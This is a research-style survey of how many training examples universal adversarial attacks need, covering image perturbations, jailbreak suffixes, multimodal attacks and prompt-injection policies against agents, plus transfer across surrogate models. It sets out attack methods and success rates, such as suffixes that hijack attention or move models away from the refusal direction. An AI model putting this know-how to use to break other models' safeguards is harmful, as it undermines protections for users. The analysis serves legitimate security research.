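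Using one fixed sign for all inputs halves the guarantee. If v or −v fools the classifier on each input in a group, at least one of the two works on at least half the group. The guarantee is then 43% in the example with λ = 0.9 and under 6% in the example with λ = 0.2. No better general guarantee is possible, because with a flat boundary between two equally common classes, λ = 1 but a fixed vector works on at most half of the inputs. To distinguish the two cases, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the term "universal direction" for a vector that works with one sign or the other. An attacker can choose the sign by testing both on fresh images. By the union bound for two fixed candidates, about 220 images are enough to estimate both success rates to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence.

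The theorem also assumes that the boundary is locally flat or bends towards the input. More exactly, every point beyond the plane tangent to the boundary at x + A(x) must get a different label from x. Kamath and colleagues call this reasonable in a small neighbourhood of x. But the neighbourhood isn't small, because the theorem's step is longer than any of the per-input perturbations, and for images close to the boundary it may be many times longer than A(x).

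*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) extends the argument to several components, using the directions of the model's gradients. Its theorem contains the same fraction, with λ replaced by the sum of the first k eigenvalues. If the first eigenvalue is 0.2 but the first ten add up to 0.9, the smallest possible loss falls from 80 points to 10. However, the attacker must then choose a combination of the ten directions separately for each input. A low intrinsic dimension therefore explains universal attacks less well than it explains why per-input attacks can work within a small subspace.

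Dohmatob and colleagues also describe a case in which the attacker needs no examples. If inputs evenly fill a bounded region that the model assigns to one class, a random vector about 1/√d times as long as a typical input pushes nearly all of them out of the region. For ImageNet, that would be about 0.25% of an image's length. Natural images evidently do not fill such regions evenly, since random vectors sixteen times as long changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels.

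### Directions in which the boundary curves

Another explanation relies on curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first analyse flat boundaries. They show that if the perpendiculars to the boundary lie in an m-dimensional subspace, there is a universal perturbation whose length grows with √m, whereas the length that random noise needs grows with √d. For deep networks, m is usually larger than the number of classes, and the resulting bound is too large to explain why real universal perturbations are so small.

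The theorem for curved boundaries assumes that the boundary bends towards the inputs along certain directions that many inputs share. A step along such a direction reaches the boundary sooner than it would if the boundary were flat. This tends to hold whether the step goes forwards or backwards, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a sign for each input, and the theorem covers single fixed vectors.

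To test this account, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary of LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, near 100 training images. They averaged the measurements and kept the most strongly curved directions. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images. The vectors were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool it on most images. Their earlier algorithm needed at least 2,000 training images to reach a comparable rate. Vectors from the subspace of perpendiculars, which is closer to what M captures, did much worse. The experiment supports the idea that inputs share vulnerable directions, but suggests per-input attack directions are not the best way to find them.

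### Results with 64 images

Kamath and colleagues tested their algorithm on VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet50, three image classifiers from the mid-2010s. They used 64 images, or 0.13% of the ImageNet validation set, and measured fooling rates on that set. For comparison, they ran the original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on the same 64 images. The sizes in the table are lengths relative to the average image.

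| Network | Method | Size 4% | Size 7.1% | Size 14.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Shared DeepFool direction | 12% | 20% | 37% |
| VGG16 | Original algorithm | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| VGG19 | Shared DeepFool direction | 11% | 19% | 33% |
| VGG19 | Original algorithm | 11% | 19% | 31% |
| ResNet50 | Shared DeepFool direction | 10% | 17% | 29% |
| ResNet50 | Original algorithm | 9% | 16% | 28% |

Shared gradient directions did about as well, reaching 38% on VGG19 at the largest size. Shared FGSM directions did slightly worse. Perturbations built from 128 or 1,024 images were no better than those built from 64. On CIFAR-10, using 100 images worked as well as using 500 or 10,000.

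If the attacker is estimating a direction and has already found it, we would expect this lack of improvement. But the direction is weak. At the smallest perturbation size, it changes 10 to 12% of labels, hardly more than random vectors of the same relative length did on CaffeNet. The original algorithm is as weak with 64 images, but it improves with more, and with 10,000 it changed over 80% of labels on several networks.

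Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, had already obtained much higher fooling rates from 64 images by using the network's hidden layers. A small perturbation changes a hidden layer's output by roughly the layer's Jacobian matrix times the perturbation. They stacked the Jacobians for the 64 images and searched for the perturbation with the greatest combined effect, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 10. The best perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 52% of 50,000 images, VGG-19 on 60% and ResNet50 on 44%. Sixteen images were enough for 56% on VGG-19. The original algorithm reached only about 20% on that network with 128 images, and Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate that it would need about 3,000 to reach 60%.

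Kamath and colleagues treat a limit of 10 per pixel value as comparable to their 4% size, but a perturbation that changes every value by the full 10 has nearly 8% of the average image's length. The 7.1% column is therefore the fairer comparison, and even at that size the shared DeepFool direction fools the networks on only 17 to 20% of images. Khrulkov and Oseledets hypothesize that a small batch approximates the whole dataset, but they do not prove that a small batch is enough. The proof by Kamath and colleagues does not prove it either, because it applies to ordinary singular vectors and Khrulkov and Oseledets use generalized ones.

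The figure of 64 also leaves out the images needed to choose a layer. On VGG-19, fooling rates ranged from 33% to 60% across the four layers that Khrulkov and Oseledets list, and an attacker must measure those rates on further images to find the best layer. The singular value, which measures the strength of the effect on a layer, can't replace those measurements, because on VGG-16 the layer with the highest fooling rate had the smallest singular value of the four.

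In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024) repeated the method on nine networks, including two vision transformers, a newer design. They built each perturbation from 256 images but used another 5,000 to choose the layer and other settings. Fooling rates ranged from 13% on EfficientNetB3 to 50% on ResNet101, with 26% and 31% on the transformers. A direct search by gradient steps did worse on all nine, with rates of 8 to 19%. Kuvshinova and colleagues suggest that such a search needs more images than there are classes (1,000 in ImageNet). Estimation therefore still beat search with few images, but on most of these networks its rates were well below those Khrulkov and Oseledets had reported for the older VGG models.

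### Text that works across many requests

An attacker cannot average or scale strings, so the matrix M has no direct counterpart for text, and the bound of order r log(d)/ε² does not apply to jailbreak strings. But language models represent text internally as vectors, and two studies from 2025 found signs of shared directions among those vectors.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) tested more than 1,000 strings against Gemma2-2B on 741 requests. Each string had been made for a single harmful request. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. The collection included unfinished strings from partway through the search, so these results don't describe only finished attacks. In a separate comparison, strings made for one request worked on an average of 35% of requests for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 11% for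 Gemma2-2B and 2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on one request can therefore be enough to produce a broadly effective string, but usually isn't, and the attacker needs other requests to find the effective strings.

Chat models receive each request inside a template that ends with a few fixed tokens, just before the answer begins. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much an attack string, rather than the request, determined the model's internal representation at the last of these tokens. Across 350 strings on Gemma2, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests on which a string worked. If a string largely displaces the request at that point, the content of the request should matter less.

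Ben-Tov and colleagues found stronger evidence than the correlation by weakening the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's text to the template's closing tokens. The test sets were built so that 60% of the attacks succeeded, and this change cut that rate to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. The models lost at most about two points on two tests of general ability.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,000 strings for each of four models, 100 for each of 100 requests. Success was again uneven. Some strings worked on many requests, some requests were vulnerable to many strings, and some strings failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. In one test on Llama-3.2-1B, only 552 of 40,000 combinations of string and request (1.4%) succeeded.

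The study relates this pattern to the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful requests and on harmless ones. On three of the four models, the best predictor of success was how far a string moved the internal state away from this direction. On Vicuna-13B, the request's own alignment with the refusal direction mattered more. Similarity of meaning between the original request and the new one accounted for less than 5% of the variation on every model.

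A refusal direction shared by many requests would explain why one string can work on many of them, much as a shared direction does for images. But it does not explain everything, since the factors Ball and colleagues studied accounted for 69% of the variation on Qwen-2.5-3B and 19% on Llama-3.2-1B.

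## Attack success measured against the number of training tasks

A curve of held-out success against training-set size, with the model and method fixed, would help an attacker decide how many tasks to collect, but few studies publish one. For image classifiers, success rises over hundreds or thousands of training images, while a recent attack on multimodal models, which take both images and text, levels off within about a hundred. For agents, the variety of the training tasks seems to matter at least as much as their number.

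### Image classifiers

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, trained a network to generate universal perturbations, using subsets of different sizes from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Perturbations learned from 50 images (five per class) made a ResNet-101 classifier misclassify 17.1% of 10,000 validation images. The rate was 80.2% with 10,000 training images and 85.1% with all 50,000. The classifier misclassifies 6.25% of clean images, so the 50-image attack added only about 11 percentage points. Hayes and Danezis's conclusion that the number of images makes no significant difference is plainly false below 10,000 images, though roughly true above that.

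With the full training set, the attack did slightly worse on the training images (83.2%) than on the validation images. The classifier had also learned from the training images, so it presumably made fewer mistakes on them before the attack.

*Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) compares perturbations trained on 500 ImageNet images with perturbations trained on 10,000, testing both on 50,000 other images. With the larger training set, the fooling rate of the paper's method rose from 52.1% to 93.2% on ResNet152 and from 89.8% to 98.0% on VGG16. Across intermediate training set sizes, the fooling rate eventually levels off.

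These success rates depend as much on the search method as on the network. On GoogLeNet with 500 images, Liu and colleagues measured 16.6% for the original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 41.7% for a standard gradient method and 68.3% for their own. With 10,000 images, the last two tied at just under 91%, so on this network the better method needed fewer images but did not reach a higher maximum. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reported over 30% for their algorithm on GoogLeNet with 500 images, so two runs of one algorithm can differ by nearly a factor of two.

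Changing which modifications are permitted can also reduce the number of training images an attack needs. In *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020) let the attacker warp the image slightly as well as add a pattern to it. With 500 training images, this attack fooled GoogLeNet on over 60% of 50,000 validation images, and with 1,000 it fooled the network on about 80%. An attack that could only add a pattern needed 4,000 images to reach the same level, even though its pattern was allowed to be a third stronger.

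The source of the images hardly matters. In *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that perturbations built from Microsoft COCO photographs had fooling rates similar to those built from ImageNet.

### A multimodal attack with 20 to 100 images

*Semantic Router*, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies an attack with a harder goal than causing a wrong label. The attacker picks several classes of image and a target text for each, and a single perturbation must make the model output the matching text word for word. In one demonstration, pictures of trucks produce a poetic description and pictures of mountains produce a statement about crayfish. The perturbation fills either a frame six pixels wide or four small patches in the corners, and the attacker has full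 access to the model.

The paper gives its training sets as 10 to 50 images and its test set as 20, but these seem to be counts for each of two classes, so the attacker would have trained on 20 to 100 images and tested on 40. A test rate of 53% is impossible with 20 images but fits 21 out of 40, and a training rate of 96% is impossible with 40 images but fits 77 out of 80. With 40 test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 21 points, rather than the 30 points it gives with 20.

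The table shows held-out success for the frame attack, with 95% Wilson intervals in brackets. These intervals are narrower than Hoeffding's margin because they use the measured rate.

| Training images | LLaVA, training | LLaVA, test | Qwen, test | InternVL, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 10% (4–23) | 85% (71–93) | 65% (50–78) |
| 40 | 100% | 53% (37–67) | 63% (47–76) | 98% (87–100) |
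| 60 | 93% | 58% (42–71) | 85% (71–93) | 90% (77–96) |
| 80 | 93% | 83% (68–91) | 95% (83–99) | 100% (91–100) |
| 100 | 96% | 95% (83–99) | 93% (80–97) | 98% (87–100) |

On LLaVA, the intervals for 20 and 100 images are far apart, so chance in the choice of test images cannot explain the improvement. The intermediate steps are less certain because the intervals for 40 and 60 images nearly coincide. Attack success with corner patches also rose, from 45% to 88% on LLaVA and from 65% to 100% on InternVL.

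The attack success rate on Qwen fell from 85% to 63% when the training set doubled. More data should not hurt, so the most likely cause is chance variation in the search. Each figure seems to come from a single perturbation, and the intervals account only for the choice of test images.

The LLaVA result with 20 images gives a rough idea of how freely a frame can fit its training set. A perturbation fixed in advance with a true success rate of 23%, the top of the interval, would work on all 20 training images with probability 0.23²⁰, or about 2 in 10 trillion. By the union bound, a search would need about 3 trillion such perturbations to choose from before it had an even chance of finding one that worked on all 20. The frame can therefore memorize a small training set, as the worst-case theory allows.

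In these tests the user's prompt was always "Describe this image". *Semantic Router* also trained perturbations on 50 different prompts and tested them on 10 new ones. Averaged over frames and corners, these perturbations succeeded 84% of the time on both Qwen and InternVL but only 14% on LLaVA. On LLaVA, success under the new prompts stayed below 40% even for the training images, so more images would not have solved the problem.

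A third test used frames from videos of 15 drives. Each drive contains five situations with ten frames each, and the attacker trained on half of the frames, apparently 25 per drive. On InternVL, the attack's average success rate was 100% on the training frames and 61% on the test frames. The test frames come from the same short stretches of video, so 61% probably overstates how well the perturbation would work on a new drive.

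### Language models and agents

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained an attack policy against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a language model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. With 100 training examples from one question-answering dataset, single attempts succeeded 87% of the time on average over 13 benchmarks. With 300 examples from three datasets, the average was 99%. Two of the benchmarks share their source with the added examples, but they started at 91% and 61%, so they can account for at most 4 of the 12 percentage points gained. The number and variety of examples increased together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

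Yin and colleagues saw a larger effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent jobs in office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging. A policy trained only on the office jobs succeeded on 24% of single attempts against GPT-5-nano. Adding jobs from the coding platform GitHub to the training set raised this to 52%. Both tests include the office jobs used in training, so neither figure is purely a held-out rate.

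*Learning to Inject* tested attacks on GPT-5-nano with eight combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, drawn from all four AgentDojo domains. A policy trained on 114 banking tasks succeeded on two of the eight, both banking tasks, in each of three runs. Strings built on five banking tasks, chosen because attacks on them worked well, averaged 10% success. The 95% interval for two successes out of eight is 7% to 59%, but a larger test with the same mix of domains would not help much, because the average depends mostly on how many banking tasks the test contains. A policy that always works in banking and never elsewhere would score 25% on this test and 100% on a test confined to banking. Universal attacks by Hofer and colleagues similarly failed on travel bookings, which were not among their training tasks.

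### The experiments side by side

The next table combines these results with two from earlier sections. Held-out success means success on tasks outside the training set, except for the overlaps just described.

| Source | System | Kind of task | Training tasks | Training success | Held-out success | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Danezis | ResNet-101 | small image | 50 | not reported | 17.1% | 10,000 |
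| Hayes and Danezis | ResNet-101 | small image | 10,000 | not reported | 80.2% | 10,000 |
| Hayes and Danezis | ResNet-101 | small image | 50,000 | 83.2% | 85.1% | 10,000 |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | VGG-F | image | 10,000 | 93.8% | 93.7% | 50,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet152 | image | 500 | not reported | 52.1% | 50,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet152 | image | 10,000 | not reported | 93.2% | 50,000 |
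| Zhang and colleagues | GoogLeNet | image | 500 | not reported | over 60% | 50,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GoogLeNet | image | 1,000 | not reported | about 80% | 50,000 |
| *Semantic Router* | LLaVA, frame | image | 20 | 100% | 10% | 40 |
| *Semantic Router* | LLaVA, frame | image | 100 | 96% | 95% | 40 |
| *Semantic Router* | InternVL, driving | video frame | 25 | 100% | 61% | 25 for each of 15 drives |
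| Zou and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | harmful request | 25 | 88% | 84% | 100 |
| Yin and colleagues | Meta-SecAlign-8B | text task with an injection | 100 | not reported | 87% | 13 benchmarks |
| Yin and colleagues | Meta-SecAlign-8B | text task with an injection | 300 | not reported | 99% | 13 benchmarks |
| Yin and colleagues | GPT-5-nano | agent job | office jobs | not reported | 24% | AgentDojo |
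| Yin and colleagues | GPT-5-nano | agent job | office and GitHub jobs | not reported | 52% | AgentDojo |
| *Learning to Inject* | GPT-5-nano | agent job | 114 | not reported | 25% | 8 |
| *Learning to Inject* | GPT-5-nano | agent job | 5 | not reported | 10% | 8 |

### Reading the curves

Let A* be the true success rate of the best attack in the attacker's set, and suppose the search always returns the attack with the highest training success. Small training sets overstate the attacker's success, so the average training curve lies at or above A*. The chosen attack's held-out success is at most A* by definition. As the number of training tasks grows, the training curve therefore approaches A* from above and the held-out curve approaches it from below.

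The gap between the training and held-out curves is estimation error, and more tasks will close it. If both curves level off at 60%, for example, the set of attacks is limiting success and more tasks will not help. On LLaVA, training success fell from 100% to 96% while held-out success rose from 10% to 95%, so the best frame for those two targets probably works on about 95% of images.

Real searches often miss the best attack, and both curves can then level off well below A*. Yin and colleagues trained attacks on the same 100 examples with three methods, which had average success rates of 5%, 48% and 87%. Someone who tried only the first method might have concluded that such attacks rarely succeed.

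*Semantic Router* contains a similar case. Success falls as the attacker adds targets. On Qwen, the frame's held-out success rate fell from 93% with two targets to 31% with nine. With eight targets, the corner patches failed completely on LLaVA and Qwen, even on the training images. The paper attributes this to the patches having too few pixels to encode so many targets. But with six targets, the patches for LLaVA worked on 75% of their training images. If the eight classes include those six, the same patches would still work on about 56% of the larger training set, so the search must have missed patches that work better than the ones it found.

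More pixels did help. On LLaVA with eight targets, patches twice as wide worked on 64% of training images and 51% of test images. With four targets, widening LLaVA's frame from six pixels to eight raised test success from 64% to 93%, while training success barely changed, from 97% to 94%. The bounds suggest that more pixels should make attacks generalize worse, since a larger set of attacks gives the attacker more ways to overfit. Perhaps good perturbations are so common in the larger set that the search can find one without exploiting quirks of the training images. This may also help explain why the warping attack of Zhang and colleagues needed fewer images than the plain one.

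Held-out success rates can help explain why an attack fell short, even when a study omits training success. Liu and colleagues reached 52.1% on ResNet152 with 500 images and 93.2% with 10,000, so far better perturbations existed within the same limits. The shortfall at 500 therefore came from overfitting or a weak search, but we can't tell which without the training success rate.

### Success on the tasks used for training

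*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* tests each universal suffix only on the 50 requests used to build it. Its best result on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, was 26 successes out of 50, against the model Mistral. That is an accurate success rate on the training requests, but it does not show how often the suffix would work on a new request.

The difference could be large. A suffix that works on 35% of all requests has about a 1% chance of working on at least 26 out of 50, so among a hundred unrelated suffixes of that quality, about one should score 52% or more. The search in this paper tries several hundred suffixes, although successive ones are closely related and so amount to fewer independent tries. Selection alone could therefore make a 35% suffix score 52%, and the results don't rule this out. AdvBench contains 500 such requests, and testing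 the finished suffix on the other 450 would have given its true rate to within 6.4 points at 95% confidence.

A per-input attack is meant to work only on the task it was trained on, so success on that task is the right measure. The same paper's results for suffixes built separately for each request therefore don't have this problem.

Partial overlap between training and test data is harder to spot than a missing test set. It can occur when neighbouring video frames are split between the two, or when a benchmark includes the training tasks. *Learning to Inject* handles one such case well by leaving GPT-5-nano out of a separate banking-only test, because the rival policy had trained on most of the tasks.

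### Measured counts beside the bounds

To compare these results with theory, we can define the measured count as the size of the smallest training set tried for which held-out success was less than ten percentage points below training success. Where a study doesn't report training success at each size, we use the success rate from its largest training set instead. Smaller sets that weren't tried might also have passed, so these counts are upper estimates.

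The bounds use ε = 0.1. The generic bound for images is d/ε², an order-of-magnitude figure. For text, it is the union bound for strings of 20 tokens at 95% confidence. The intrinsic-dimension formula is r log(d)/ε², with its unknown constant set to 1 and r set to 5, as in the earlier example. None of these studies measured r. The frame in *Semantic Router* covers 7,056 pixels, which makes d = 21,168.

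| Experiment | Measured count | Generic bound | Bound ÷ count | Intrinsic-dimension formula | Formula ÷ count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 307,000 | 31 | 4,000 | 0.4 |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 500 | 15 million | 30,000 | 6,000 | 12 |
| LLaVA, frame | 100 | 2.1 million | 21,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, suffix | 25 | 10,560 | 420 | does not apply | – |

The generic bound is too high by a factor of between 31 and 30,000. The LLaVA experiment allows a rough check on how much of this excess comes from covering every possible perturbation. The search there effectively chose among at least 3 trillion perturbations, since with fewer it would hardly have overfitted 20 images so badly. For 3 trillion candidates, the union bound requires about 1,600 images, which is 16 times the measured count. Counting fewer perturbations therefore cannot remove all of the excess.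 The rest arises because the bound must hold even for the most misleading candidate, which the search evidently did not return when it had 100 images.

The ratio is lowest for CIFAR-10, partly because its images have only 3,072 values each. An inefficient attack may also have lowered it, since the counts for ImageNet depended heavily on the search method.

The intrinsic-dimension formula comes closer to the measured counts, but its result depends on the assumed r. Even at the smallest value, r = 1, it gives about 1,000 images for the LLaVA frame, ten times the measured count. The formula gives the number of images needed to estimate the shared direction accurately, whereas an attacker needs only a perturbation that works. On CIFAR-10, the formula gives a number below the measured count. This does not contradict the theorem, because Hayes and Danezis trained a generator instead of combining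 per-input directions.

Such a ratio doesn't make sense for the agent experiments, because six of the eight combinations used to test the policy trained on 114 banking tasks were outside its training distribution.

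## Transfer to models the attacker did not train on

When an attacker can't inspect the target, the surrogate models form a second sample, which is often small even when training images are plentiful.

### Transferability error

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, treat each model as a random draw. Let θ be the weights of a model from some distribution, and let ℓ(θ, x) be that model's loss on a modified input x. The population loss L(x) is the average of ℓ(θ, x) over the whole distribution, and L̂(x) is the average over N surrogates. If x* is the permitted modification with the highest population loss, the transferability error of x is

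TE(x) = L(x*) − L(x).

An error of zero means that no permitted modification would do more damage to the average model than x does. x may still do little damage, because even x* is weak if most models resist every permitted modification. Yao and colleagues define the error for a single input, but the definition also covers a universal perturbation if ℓ stands for a model's average loss over many inputs.

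The attacker cannot compute L, so they choose the x with the highest L̂. Its transferability error is then at most twice the largest difference between L and L̂, for the same reason that the best-scoring string earlier could fall 2ε short of the best one. With probability at least 1 − δ, Yao and colleagues prove that

TE(x) ≤ 4 Rad + β √( (18γ/N) ln(2^(2+1/γ) H/δ) ).

Here β is the largest possible loss, γ is any number above 1, and H measures how strongly the surrogates depend on one another.

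Rad is again a Rademacher complexity, with surrogates in place of tasks, so it is high if some input can usually be found that hurts a random half of them and spares the rest. For fully connected networks with l layers,

Rad ≤ (√(2l ln 2) + 1) BT/√N,

where B is the length of the longest input. T multiplies together, layer by layer, the norm of the largest weight matrix among the surrogates. Quadrupling the number of surrogates halves this limit, and smaller weights also lower it. But T grows quickly with depth. For three layers with norms of 2 and inputs of length 1, the first term is at most 97/√N, and bringing that down to 0.1 would take about 950,000 surrogates.

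The second term is easier to evaluate. If the surrogates are independent, H = 1, and with β = 1 and δ = 0.05 the term is at least √(91/N), which stays above 1 until N reaches 92. Since the transferability error can't exceed 1 here, the bound is uninformative for an attacker with fewer than 92 surrogates. If instead all N surrogates are copies of one model picked at random from K equally likely ones, H grows exponentially with N and cancels the division by N. The second term then approaches β√(18 ln K) rather than zero, as it should, because extra copies add no information.

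"Diversity" has a second meaning in the paper. For squared loss, L(x) is exactly the sum of the loss of the average prediction, which Yao and colleagues call vulnerability, and the variance of the predictions, which they call diversity. They conclude that attackers should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse, but this doesn't follow from the decomposition. Suppose the right answer is +1 and every model outputs either +1 or −1. If the attack fools half of the models, vulnerability and diversity are both 1 and the loss is 2. If it fools all of them, the loss rises to 4 even though diversity falls to 0. The argument for diverse surrogates depends instead on H, which measures dependence between their weights.

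In the experiments, attack success against a separate ResNet-18 rose as the number of surrogate models increased, up to 18. The variance was at most about a tenth of the loss, so it had little effect on the result.

### How the surrogate's own training matters

In *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wang and Farnia (2022) keep the class of target models fixed and vary the number of inputs n. They score an attack rule by the lowest loss it causes on any classifier in the class. The generalization error is the score on n training inputs minus the score on the whole population. For rules derived from a sufficiently smooth surrogate, their upper bound on this error has two parts. The first falls as 1/√n. The second is proportional to ln(n)/n and to the norm of the whole data matrix. That norm usually grows like √n, so the second part usually falls as ln(n)/√n,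 only slightly more slowly than the first. The second part also increases with the capacity of the targets and the size of the surrogate's weights.

A surrogate with smaller weights therefore gives an attack whose score carries over better to new inputs, though the score may still be low. For example, a surrogate that ignores its input has a very favorable bound but yields no perturbation.

The evidence that surrogates that generalize better also transfer better is experimental. Wang and Farnia trained surrogates and targets on separate halves of the data, then built per-input attacks. On CIFAR-10, stopping an Inception surrogate's training early cut the gap between its training and test accuracy from 52 points to 7, and raised the attacks' success rate against VGG-16 from 12.7% to 19.8%. Limiting the weights of an AlexNet surrogate raised the success rate from 10.5% to 16.2%. Success also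 rose on the other image datasets, but both interventions change more about a surrogate than how well it generalizes.

### Are models independent draws?

Real models share training data, architectures and methods, and many are modified copies of others. Suppose a fixed attack's successes on any two surrogates have correlation ρ. Then N surrogates give as much information about its average success as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, eight surrogates are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above 2.

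*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* describes a test on ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random seed, which makes them close to independent draws from one distribution. Universal perturbations built from 20 images worked about as well on unseen networks as on the surrogates used to build them, or slightly less well. Using seven surrogates instead of one made no apparent difference. One surrogate is therefore nearly enough for an attacker whose target is this similar to it, but success on such targets is little evidence that the attack will transfer to a different kind of network.

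The number of surrogates matters more when the models vary. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used up to 64 image classifiers of many designs to build per-input attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label. Success on unseen classifiers grew with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. This held only for search methods that keep the surrogates' gradients from cancelling one another. In attacks built with twelve image encoders as surrogates and a larger perturbation, GPT-4o mentioned the attacker's chosen object in 52% of its descriptions when the object was a car and 99% when it was a cat.

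The theory from Liu, Chen and colleagues doesn't explain the curve. It assumes independent models and predicts an average excess loss of d/(2N) when N is large, where d is the number of pixel values and N is the number of surrogates. For 64 surrogates and 224-by-224-pixel images, the predicted loss is 1,176, while the losses in the experiments were between about 0 and 10. The researchers note that their models are not strictly independent draws and that the theorems don't directly describe the measurements.

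### Images that failed to transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested universal jailbreak images on more than 40 models that take both images and text in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Three of the images were each optimized against eight models at once. Each image worked on all eight of those models, even for requests not used in the optimization, but did not work on any model outside the eight.

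Images did transfer partially between closely related models. Schaeffer and colleagues started four models from identical weights and trained them on overlapping data. An image built on one of them (the surrogate) raised the others' scores for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the surrogate itself. Transfer weakened as a single model continued training. An image built on eight "highly similar" surrogates brought the score close to its ceiling on most targets, but had no effect on a version trained in two stages instead of one. Nobody has defined "highly similar", so an attacker would have had trouble predicting that failure.

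*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* offers an explanation. If two networks compute the same function but their internal representations are rotated relative to each other, a change to the input harms both equally, but a change to one network's internal representation is as likely to help as to harm when copied to the other. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the size of the copied change's effect averages about √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the first network, or 1.2% when H = 4,096. On this account, image attacks should transfer less well than text attacks because an image reaches the language model as a change to its internal state, whereas text is ordinary input. The paper's text suffixes, each optimized on two vision-language models, did transfer to some of 14 others. A single suffix could succeed 100% of the time on one model and never on another, with some sign of better transfer between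 models that shared a language model.

The negative result has not held up as a general rule. Cui, Li and colleagues (*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, 2026) built a universal image using one surrogate model. Its average success rate was 71% on five other open models and 32% on three commercial ones, compared with 41% and 20% without an attack, so the image added about 30 and 12 points.

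The measure of success can matter as much as the choice of models. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) used universal images to generate faint noise for ordinary photographs. The noise changed the models' answers in 66.4% of 6,615 comparisons, but the attacker's chosen content appeared in any form in only 50 of them (0.756%). The number of comparisons matches what you would get by testing each attack only on the two, three or four models it was trained on. If the tests were run that way, the low figure shows failure on the training models, and the experiment provides no evidence about transfer.

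### Text attacks on chatbots and agents

Text attacks transfer more often than image attacks, but unevenly. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) retested the approach of Zou and colleagues on more models. Suffixes built only on Vicuna models transferred to Guanaco-7B but did poorly on Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, three families trained on preference data to be safe. Suffixes built on those safer models did not transfer reliably either.

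Human attackers have found prompts that transfer more widely. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition with 22 models and 44 scenarios, in which participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Most successful attacks were specific to one behaviour and one model. To find the exceptions, the organizers linked nearly identical prompts aimed at different behaviours and selected groups that covered at least five behaviours and two models. One template with a slot for the harmful task succeeded on 58% of behaviours for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 33% for both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B.

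These groups were drawn from successful attacks, so they show that universal attacks exist but not how likely a new attack is to transfer. The organizers also ran a fairer test by replaying a selection of attacks on models that had not taken part, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Most of the 19 models they tested broke their rules on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts, and an attacker who can make that many attempts needs only one of the attacks to transfer.

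The competition also suggests that some surrogates are more informative than others. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. But an attack that works on a weaker model may fail on more robust ones. The organizers of the 2026 competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* released 95 attacks that worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models. They selected these attacks because the attacks had failed to transfer, so the number does not show how common such failures are.

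### More inputs or more surrogates

Suppose an attacker measures a fixed attack on n random inputs and N random models. The variance of the measured success rate is

σ²_model/N + σ²_input/n + σ²_rest/(nN),

where the first two variances describe differences between models and between inputs, and the third covers whatever remains. More inputs shrink the last two terms and leave the first untouched.

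If an attack works on a random 90% of inputs for half of all models and on 10% for the other half, the success rate measured with 4 models and 25 inputs has a standard deviation of 20.2 percentage points. Using 2,500 inputs reduces this only to 20.0, while using 8 models and 25 inputs reduces it to 14.3.

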